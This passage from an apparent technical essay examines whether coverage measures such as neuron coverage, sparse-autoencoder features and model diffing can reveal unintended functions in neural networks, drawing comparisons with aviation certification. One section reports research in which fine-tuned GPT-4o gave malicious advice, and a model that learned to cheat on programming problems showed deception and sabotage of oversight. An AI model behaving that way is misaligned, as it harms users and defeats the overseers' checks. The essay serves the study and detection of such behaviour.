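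All these studies count adversarial examples or similar wrong answers as faults. A digit reader that mistakes a 4 for a 9 is failing at its intended task, whereas an unintended function would perform a different task. The experiments have the same limitation as those on Java programs and avionics subsystems, since none planted an unrequested function to see whether coverage would expose it.

### A measure without discrete units

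Some researchers concluded that thresholds were the problem. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. For a layer with $m$ neurons, it is the average size of the entries in their covariance matrix:

$$\text{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|.$$

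The values for all layers are then added together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that this is not a coverage measure, because it can fall when testers add tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

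Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the measure excludes the other two and the value stays at 100. If +5 and −5 come first, it includes all four and the value ends at 62.5. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the order lowered the result by up to 10.42 percent.

NLC also has no maximum, so there is no equivalent of 100 percent at which testers may stop. Kim and colleagues attribute this difficulty to the networks themselves, because a neuron's output varies continuously, whereas statements and branches are separate units that engineers can count. Calculating a percentage requires dividing the neuron's range of outputs, and there is no natural place to divide it. Kim and colleagues do not rule out a continuous measure that never falls, perhaps one based on volume, but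 they expect it to be hard to compute and interpret.

### Coverage in language models

Nearly all of this work concerned networks that process images. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question in transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention modules combine information from different tokens.

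Ren and colleagues selected six open models: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. They give detailed results for Llama-2, BERT and T5. The models performed four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and two text-generation tasks, translation and summarisation. The researchers used seven measures: neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, its upper-side variant, NLC, the version of NLC that ignores tests that lower it, and a measure of causal links between layers. They used three thresholds for neuron coverage and three values of $k$ for multisection coverage, for a total of 11 settings, or 33 configurations across the three models with detailed results.

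They left out sign-sign coverage because of the computation it requires. It compares tests in pairs, and 5,000 tests form about 12.5 million pairs. For each pair, the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons.

The first experiment used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, along with two altered copies of each. One copy had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How". The other had a similar change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage responds to errors, the copies that caused wrong answers should increase it much more than the others.

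Both sets of texts added a lot of coverage, almost all of it because the texts were new. In the models built like Llama-2, for instance, the harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the error-causing ones by 22.1. On average, the error-causing texts added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the harmless ones. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but the effect is far too small for a tester to identify which inputs matter.

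The results also support the objections to two of the measures. At a threshold of 0.25, the original texts already gave BERT 100 percent neuron coverage, so adding more texts could not raise it. NLC fell in all nine classification cases when the researchers added the error-causing texts.

Coverage was a much better indicator of how varied the tests were. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made by slightly altering a small sample of them over and over. They expected the original set to have the highest coverage, followed by a large set of altered copies and then a smaller one. This held in 26 of the 33 configurations for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. In another experiment, they compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33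 configurations.

The result for altered copies depends on a disputed assumption. Ren and colleagues took the design from Yuan and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues argue that the expected order may be wrong. Many altered copies of one image look alike to a person but can produce quite different activity inside a network, so a measure of internal activity could correctly count them as varied. This objection applies less to the comparison of categories, since texts about two subjects differ in a way that matters for the task.

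Finally, the researchers used coverage to guide test generation. They altered 1,000 texts at random, kept the altered versions that increased coverage as starting points for further changes, and stopped after 10,000 new texts.

| Guidance | Error-causing texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Upper-side boundary coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
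| All three | 2,045 |

The gain from neuron coverage alone is small enough to be due to chance. Using all three measures produced 29 percent more error-causing texts than no guidance and took about four and a half minutes of extra computing. This result is more favourable than that of Harel-Canada and colleagues, perhaps because the guidance here only selects among random changes and does not compete with an attack. A tester with a fixed budget could reasonably use coverage this way, or to pick a varied sample from a large pool of texts.

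These numbers are much harder to use as evidence that a language model has no unintended function. The largest model in the study has 7 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models have. Ren and colleagues also average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. This keeps the computation manageable, but if a neuron responds strongly to only one token out of 128, that response adds less than a hundredth of its size to the average. A function that depends on one rare word could therefore have almost no effect on the measured coverage.

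### Neurons without functions or requirements

Structural coverage analysis relies on functions that have code of their own and on detailed requirements for that code. Neurons lack both.

Pei and colleagues justified neuron coverage partly by citing research in which each neuron tended to respond to its own feature of the input. They admit in a footnote that this is not always so, and one of their experiments measured how many active neurons different images share. In the digit-reading network with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 46, more than half the number activated by a single image.

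An unintended function can therefore run on neurons that the tests have already covered, and may go untested even when coverage is high. The toy network is an extreme case, since its fault exists only when both neurons are high. *NPC* (2022) makes a related criticism, that it is unclear whether activating one more neuron triggers any new decision. The neurons missing from a low coverage figure may therefore do nothing new.

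The lack of requirements would remain a problem even if every neuron had a single clear function. In the spoiler program, engineers tried to trace the maintenance branch back to a requirement and found none. Tracing cannot separate wanted neurons from unwanted ones, because every neuron's weights come from the same training data and procedure. If a neuron stays inactive throughout a test campaign, engineers therefore cannot tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the neuron should not be there.

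Testers can still search for an input that activates the neuron, as Pei and colleagues do with DeepXplore, but no requirement states the correct output for that input. If the tester accepts whatever the network produces, the test has the same defect as one written from the source code. Pei and colleagues avoid this by comparing several networks and treating disagreement as a sign of error. If all the networks learned the same unintended function from similar data, they would agree and the test would pass. Sun and colleagues instead require the network to give the same answer for an altered input as for a nearby one with a known label. This catches errors close to known examples, but an unintended function may respond to inputs unlike any of them.

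Neuron coverage also does not show what the network failed to learn. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) notes that high coverage may only mean that the test data share the biases of the training data. If the training images contained no snow, the network may have no neurons that respond to snow, and tests without snow could still cover every neuron. In aircraft software, requirements coverage analysis generally catches missing functions.

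The two problems need separate remedies. Engineers might reduce the overlap by measuring coverage of units that correspond more closely to functions, such as the features that interpretability researchers extract from a model's activity. If they found such a unit unexercised, they would have some idea of what it responds to, but they would still need a requirement to decide whether the model should have it.

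## Using learned features as the units of coverage

Neurons are poor units of coverage because each takes part in many functions, but engineers may be able to measure features instead. Many interpretability researchers think that a model represents each concept as a feature, which is a direction in its internal activity, or a particular combination of neuron outputs. If they are right, a coverage report could list features that the tests never activated, much as an ordinary report lists lines of code that never ran.

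### More concepts than neurons

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in tiny networks that had to squeeze many inputs through a narrow layer and then restore them. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

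| Concept present | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's output by the number in that concept's row, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only the first concept is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network recovers 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present together, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are present, the outputs cancel and it recovers none of them.

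Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once, as in most text. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes how the toy network can store more concepts as each becomes rarer. But in the version of the model in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a layer that is too narrow may represent some concepts and drop the others.

Neuron coverage can miss a concept in this example. A test with the first concept activates neuron 1 and a test with the second activates neuron 2, so the two tests achieve 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of zero even though the third concept has never appeared. Counting directions instead gives a coverage of two out of three and identifies the missing one.

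### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in a real model in advance. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that they train on recordings of the model's activity. It tries to rebuild the activity $x$ at some layer from a dictionary of $F$ directions $d_i$, using as few of them as possible:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

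Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and training sets the directions $d_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $b_i$. The training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features, or using them strongly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Suppose the dictionary contains the three directions in the table, the activity is $(1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Strengths of 1, 0 and 0 rebuild the activity exactly, and so do strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The first set has a loss of 0.1 and the second a loss of 0.25, so training favours the one with a single active feature. The penalty also pushes strengths below their true values. A strength of 0.95 has a slightly lower loss than a strength of 1, and if the true strength were 0.05 or less, the loss would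 be lowest with the feature inactive.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted features this way from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm and to security flaws in code.

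They trained dictionaries of three sizes:

| Features in the dictionary | Share that never fired on 10 million tokens | Features remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. A person can read a description of one feature and guess what sort of text would activate it, which is rarely possible for a neuron.

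### Comparing an evaluation with the dictionary

With a dictionary in hand, engineers can measure feature coverage in four steps:

1. They run the model on a large and varied collection of text, and record the set $R$ of features that exceed a threshold at least once.
2. They run the evaluation set and record the set $E$ of features that fire there.
3. They compute the coverage, $|R \cap E| / |R|$.
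4. They read the descriptions of the features in $R$ but not in $E$, which form a list of things the evaluation never touched.

The first step matters because a feature that never activates on any text may be a flaw in the dictionary. The amount of text needed to check this varies. According to *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), thousands of prompts can activate over 99 percent of the features in some dictionaries for a model's first layer, while dictionaries for deeper layers have more features that stay inactive.

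Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, applied a version of this to five open models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with a dictionary of about 45,000 features, and ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. They compared the benchmarks with the whole dictionary instead of a separate collection of text, and scored each feature $c$ on each benchmark $b$ by

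$$\chi^{(b,c)} = \frac{\text{total activity of feature } c \text{ in } b}{\text{average total activity of all features in } b}.$$

A score of 1 means the benchmark exercises the feature as much as an average one. A feature counted as missing if its average score over the ten benchmarks was close to zero.

Individually, nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30 percent of the features in the dictionary, but together the ten missed 314, about 1 percent. These 314 included features described as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". One of the most heavily exercised features concerned English Premier League football.

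That 30 percent is less concerning because some features are irrelevant to a given benchmark. A mathematics benchmark, for example, has no reason to cover football. When the researchers asked a language model which features were relevant to each benchmark, it selected between 5 and 35 percent of them. But the benchmarks also missed some relevant features. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, missed one described as the need for a thorough and objective assessment of evidence. In a separate analysis with another model, SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, barely exercised features for compilers and computer security, which is consistent with its twelve source projects, none of which is about either subject.

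Bohacek and colleagues found that the scores hardly changed when they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the questions. But they averaged each feature's activity over all the tokens in a question, which can hide a response to one rare word, as in the study by Ren and colleagues. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using each feature's highest activity on any token.

Li and colleagues measured the coverage of training examples, counting only features that a language model judged relevant to the task. They then wrote new examples for the missing features. For detecting toxic requests, coverage correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the model trained on the examples. With the number of new examples fixed at 200, performance also rose as they covered 30, 60, 90 and then 100 percent of the missing features. The number of examples therefore cannot explain this gain,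 although it might have explained the gains in the studies of Java programs. These results are good evidence that features can correspond to differences that matter for a known task, but they don't test whether features reveal an unknown capability.

Even where the features are meaningful, a covered feature only shows that some text in the evaluation activated it. Under DO-178C, code counts as exercised only after a comparison with a requirement, which feature coverage doesn't include. A question about compilers may activate the compiler feature whether the model answers it well or badly, and a news story about forged cheques may activate a forgery feature without testing whether the model can forge a cheque. Bohacek and colleagues make the same distinction and infer capability only from benchmark scores. An uncovered feature is a reason to write a test, but it doesn't show that the model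 can do anything with the concept or that the developer would object if it could.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Much of what a large model contains has no individual justification, so reading the whole feature dictionary would be a poor way to look for additions. Programmers face a similar problem with large programs and usually review only what changed since the last version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares this practice to model diffing, which looks for differences between two models. Model diffing is this field's closest equivalent to reviewing a code change for additions that nobody requested.

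A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It gives both models the same feature strengths $f_j$, but each has its own direction for every feature. For a base model and the chat model that further training made from it,

$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

If the base model makes no use of a feature, its direction there should shrink to zero length. Researchers therefore look at the ratio

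$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|},$$

which is about 0.5 for a shared feature and close to 1 for one that only the chat model has.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this ratio can mislead. When the standard method was used to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, it reported 3,176 features that only the chat model had, but most of these also existed in the base model. One cause was the side effect of the penalty term. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.04 in the base model would appear new. The other cause was that the crosscoder sometimes rebuilt the same concept in the base model from different features.

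Minder and colleagues reduced both problems by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The remaining features involved behaviors such as refusing requests and noticing false statements by the user. But the method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing one that now fires in different situations. For a DO-178C team, the first would be new code and the second a new call to existing code, and both would need a review.

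Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different developers, reserving part of the dictionary for each model to make differences easier to find. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls copyright-based refusals, which they had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The behaviour is unexpected to an outside reviewer, but OpenAI may have trained it on purpose, so it is not necessarily an unrequested capability.

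They state that most of the features reserved for one model did not capture a meaningful difference, and they recommend using the method for screening and then running tests. They also warn that when a feature is exclusive to one model, the other may still represent the same concept in another way. Their version can struggle to compare a model with its fine-tuned successor, which is the comparison that matters most for reviewing additions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a variant for narrow fine-tuning.

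### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a simpler comparison to investigate an unintended effect of fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

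They trained one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity and applied it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions of the model on 44 questions that tend to bring out malicious answers, and measured how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original model and checked whether its answers became malicious, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent. This left the ten features with the strongest effect.
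4. They read the texts that activated those ten features most.

The most powerful feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Among the models tested, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the rest. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

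The researchers then mixed good and bad training examples. Models began giving malicious answers once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active with 5 percent bad data, when the models still gave no malicious answers in the evaluation. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model gave no malicious answers in the same evaluation, but it showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

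This is the best evidence here that comparing features can reveal what an evaluation misses, but Wang and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. They chose the features using questions that elicit the behaviour, and they point out that the fine-tuning was brief and its effect prominent. When they ranked features by activity on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so a reviewer could have found them by reading 100 descriptions. But the researchers don't know whether checking the features' effects would work without questions that elicit the behaviour.

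The feature also existed before the fine-tuning. The autoencoder had learned it from the kind of text used in GPT-4o's original training, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it more active. In aviation terms, this is more like a changed setting that switches on deactivated code than a new branch. A reviewer who looked only for features that the base model lacked would have missed it.

Fine-tuning also changes features for harmless reasons. For example, training a model on car advice will make its car-related features more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a comparison that cancels out these subject-related changes. It keeps the 200 features that rose most for each subject, and people still have to pick out the suspicious ones by reading the feature descriptions.

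### Features that depend on the dictionary

A model can have many dictionaries of features, unlike a program, which has one set of statements. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, shared only 30 percent of their features. Among nine dictionaries for a smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others, and many of those features had clear descriptions. A feature coverage of 90 percent therefore means little unless the engineers also say which dictionary they used.

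More data helps somewhat, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that features become more reproducible as training continues. Bohacek and colleagues found similar themes among the gaps when they used another model's dictionary, although the individual features differed. Engineers could probably find more gaps by using several dictionaries, but they could not know when they had found them all.

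Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many features a dictionary recovers when the true features are known. They built artificial activity from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with some features much rarer than others. Three of four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activity. The autoencoders recovered mostly the common features. This is a serious weakness for finding unintended functions, because a function that ran as rarely as the self-test at 1,234 feet would be among the most likely to be missing from the dictionary.

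On real models, Korznikov and colleagues also tried autoencoders with some parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for feature clarity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour. A clear description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the model's activity instead of a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, the toxic persona feature was useful because it predicted and controlled the malicious answers, whether or not another dictionary would contain it.

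No dictionary captures all of a model's activity. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variation unexplained. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used a simple linear rule to predict about half of this kind of error from the original activity. The other half seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so larger dictionaries may not remove it. The unexplained activity also affects behaviour. In the Gemma comparison by Minder and colleagues, the part that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour over full responses as the part it rebuilt.

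### Labels and combinations

People or language models usually write a feature's description after looking at the texts that activate it most, which can make the feature seem more specific than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active mostly on text unrelated to the bridge, though at lower strengths. An evaluation could therefore cover the feature even if none of its texts mentioned the bridge. A higher activation threshold would reduce this problem, but the coverage figure would then depend on the threshold, as it does for neurons.

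A feature's label is also weak evidence of what the model will do. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and for biological weapons, but warned against reading too much into them, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. A missing feature therefore does not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

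The hardest problem for feature coverage is that a capability may have no feature of its own. Suppose a model can imitate a particular person's writing, knows how banks lay out their letters and can describe an account problem convincingly. An evaluation might activate the features for all three with separate, harmless questions, and coverage would be complete. Together, these abilities let the model write a fraudulent letter from a bank manager, which no question tested. The toy network with two hidden neurons failed in the same way when both neurons were high at once. Li and colleagues suspect that features from a single layer are not enough to capture sophisticated reasoning, which may depend on many layers working together.

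Testers could count combinations of features, but a dictionary of 45,000 features has about a billion pairs and 15 trillion groups of three. A single text exercises many combinations at once, but no evaluation could cover more than a small share of the larger groups. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures combinations, but only among a small set of directions extracted from known harmful prompts. This keeps the number manageable but restricts the search to kinds of harm that people have already thought of.

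## How aviation assesses learned components without code coverage

Companies want to use neural networks in aircraft now, so regulators cannot wait for researchers to agree on what to count inside one. Code coverage does not help, because one test can exercise all of a network's code. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a deeper problem with learned components, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training. Nothing in their source code traces to design intent, so a backward trace would flag all of it. Cofer did not think formal methods could fill the gap yet either.

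Certifiers have responded by limiting learned components to tasks where failure does little harm, testing them across the conditions they will meet, asking for an argument that any extra functionality is harmless, and adding conventional software that steps in when they behave incorrectly. Most of these measures limit the damage an unintended function could do, but none finds one the way coverage analysis finds the maintenance branch.

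### The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour

Both the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, rely on an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a component is meant to work. For a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the domain might include daylight, dry or wet pavement and speeds up to 20 knots.

In technical meetings with industry, the FAA has defined a model's unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside this domain, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Its output for inputs inside the domain is intended behaviour.

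The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour leaves out unwanted behaviour inside the domain. The toy network with two hidden neurons must never give an output above 1, but it gives 2 for the permitted input $(1,1)$. Under the FAA's definition, that output is intended because the input is permitted. Similarly, if all 256 combinations in the spoiler table are permitted, the entry that raises the spoilers in flight is intended. Under DO-178C, that entry would be unintended because no requirement specifies it.

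To address such errors, the FAA also expects companies to set requirements for a model's precision, expected error, level of confidence in its output, sensitivity to small changes in the input and completeness of data. But a rare function has little effect on an average. If a network gives a dangerous output for 1 in 100,000 permitted inputs, a random set of 10,000 tests has only about a 10 percent chance of including one of them. If it does include one, the measured error rate is only 0.01 percent.

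The definition also depends on where the developers draw the domain's boundary. If they extend the taxiing domain to include snow, everything the network does in snow changes from unintended to intended, even though the network hasn't changed. Copying a stray branch of code into the requirements would similarly make it intended. Extending the domain is less arbitrary because the FAA expects data that cover the whole domain, but those data give the correct output only for the sampled conditions.

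### Jobs where a failure matters little

DO-178C requires no structural coverage at level D, so a level D network can comply without any substitute for it. Collins Aerospace chose a level D function, Recommended Cruise Level, for a trial with the FAA. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow the suggestion. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

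The FAA handled the project through an issue paper, a document it uses to settle how a company can show compliance when a design raises new questions. Collins first submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, and the approved issue paper applies that method to several of the FAA's equipment standards. The FAA approved only a way to show that this network complies, not neural networks in general. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual assurance still applied in full to the network, even though it was only one part of the software.

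Suppose this network had learned to recommend 12,000 feet for one unusual combination of weight and temperature. The pilot might ignore the advice, or follow it and waste some fuel. Nobody would have to find the error before approval, because the safety assessment already accepts that the advice may be wrong. The same reasoning applies to ordinary level D code. This reasoning provides no evidence that unintended functions are absent, and it no longer holds when the pilot cannot check the output in time.

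Both agencies are starting with less critical uses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap proposes to begin with functions such as level D advisers and to approve only networks that stay fixed after training. EASA will initially accept no learned components at level A or B, and it limits the others to offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network before delivery on examples with known answers. The agencies differ more in method. The FAA wants to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules, while EASA writes the objectives first.

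### Covering the operating conditions

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, works on new inputs and tolerates disturbances. The usual development process follows a V, down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the model and verifying it, which makes a W. Among other things, developers must check that their data suit the operational design domain, quantify how well the model generalises, and show that the model does not degrade when it is converted to run on the aircraft computer.

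The closest thing to a coverage rule in this framework is the request in EASA's guidance for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", where ODD stands for operational design domain. The guidance does not specify how complete the coverage must be. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it by dividing each operating condition into intervals and counting the combinations of intervals that the tests reach.

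Their example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to change their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Intervals | Intervals after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
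| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The simplification removes 99.7 percent of the combinations. In Stefani and colleagues' scenarios, the other aircraft always flies level, so its vertical speed needs only one interval. They also dropped the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions or movements of the aircraft.

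Next, they excluded encounters that they considered unable to end in a near miss. If $\tau$ is the number of seconds to closest approach, the largest altitude difference that can still shrink to 100 feet is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right).$$

With 6 seconds left, for example, the limit is 420 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above is no threat. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit reaches 1,500 feet and excludes nothing. The remaining 76,416 combinations also leave out encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

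A combination counts as covered if at least one test falls inside it. An existing set of 1.97 million simulated states covered 2,001 combinations, or 2.62 percent. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, and more than two-thirds of the combinations they reached were among those Stefani and colleagues excluded. The analysis also lists every missing combination so engineers can simulate it next.

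That list is easier to use than a list of inactive neurons. An entry might describe another aircraft 300 feet above, a climb of 1,000 feet per minute and 20 seconds to closest approach. An engineer can work out the right advice for that situation from the requirements, so the test can have an expected result.

The exclusions are more questionable. The altitude limit holds whatever the network does, because it depends only on how fast the aircraft can climb or descend. But excluding aircraft that are moving apart could miss a dangerous error. Suppose the other aircraft is 500 feet above, the pilot is descending and 40 seconds remain. If the network wrongly advised a climb, the two aircraft could meet. Stefani and colleagues' claim that their method discards no safety-relevant combination is therefore true in this case only if the network gives sensible advice, which the tests are supposed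 to check. Dropping the previous advisory has a similar weakness, because a test with one previous advisory counts for all nine, even though the previous advisory influences the next one.

A single test is enough to cover a combination, although each one spans 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second. Testing could therefore easily miss a function as narrow as the self-test at exactly 1,234 feet, even in a covered combination. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a combination does not verify the behaviour there, and that covering the inputs does not guarantee coverage of what the network represents internally.

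### Innocuity and the trouble with parts

Another approach accepts that a product may contain things nobody asked for and requires them to be harmless. It comes from a working group that grew out of an FAA workshop in December 2015. The group looked for a small set of properties that would justify approving a product however its developers had built it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, published by NASA, explains the three it chose:

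- Intent means that the written record of what the product should do is a correct and complete account of what the people with a stake in it need.
- Correctness means that the product does what the record describes, in all foreseeable conditions, including abnormal ones.
- Innocuity means that if the record does not require some part of the product, that part has no unacceptable impact.

The record is formally called the "defined intended behavior" and is typically a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, so an unneeded part may waste memory but must not create a hazard that the assessors ruled out. The safety assessment must also cover the whole product, so a company cannot call a part innocuous just because nobody examined it.

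Holloway gives two reasons for not banning unneeded parts outright. Developers often reuse an existing item when they need only some of it, and the property gives extra assurance that derived requirements cause no safety problems. In the spoiler program, the maintenance branch fails the test because it can raise the spoilers in flight. The unused semaphore functions in a bought operating system pass if the team shows that they cannot affect safety. DO-178C calls for nearly the same result, but its default is that the team will remove code with no requirement.

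A company must show innocuity with an argument supported by evidence, and there is no prescribed method for finding the unneeded parts. Daw and Holloway explain in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that companies using these properties must propose and defend both the objectives and the activities that meet them. Holloway also notes that nobody has conclusively shown the three properties to be sufficient.

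The word "part" is hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers can label the maintenance branch "not required" and examine what it does, but no group of weights in a network comes with that label. A company could make innocuity trivially true by claiming that its network has no unneeded parts, and a regulator could reply that the whole network is suspect, but neither position would help anyone find a hazard.

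In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw tried to make the argument for a real network. Their system, ADIMA, identifies the colour of an LED connected to an aircraft computer from its voltage at several different currents. The system would be level D if used for cabin lighting and level A if used for emergency lighting. One small network classifies the colour. Another, an autoencoder, compresses the measurements into two numbers and produces an approximate reconstruction from them. A large reconstruction error suggests that the device is unlike anything in the training data.

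The colour network correctly classified every LED in its training and validation data. When the researchers connected motors or nothing instead of an LED, it still output a colour every time, usually with complete confidence. The autoencoder detected these cases, so the system could reject them before acting on the colour.

For the level A version, Luettig and colleagues based innocuity on four premises:

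1. They have identified the unintended behaviours that come from using a neural network, namely problems with stability, generalisation, unfamiliar inputs, data that drift over time, and gaps in the data or the operational design domain.
2. Adding 10 percent noise to the data does not affect performance.
3. Changes in the network do not affect performance.
4. Outliers do not affect the safety of the system.

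These premises concern kinds of misbehaviour, and none identifies a part of the network that the requirements do not need. This may be the only workable reading of innocuity for a network, but it makes the conclusion depend on a complete list of those kinds. Luettig and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness in their argument, because developers cannot be sure they have covered every source of unintended behaviour. The researchers also lacked a numerical measure of whether their test data were sufficient.

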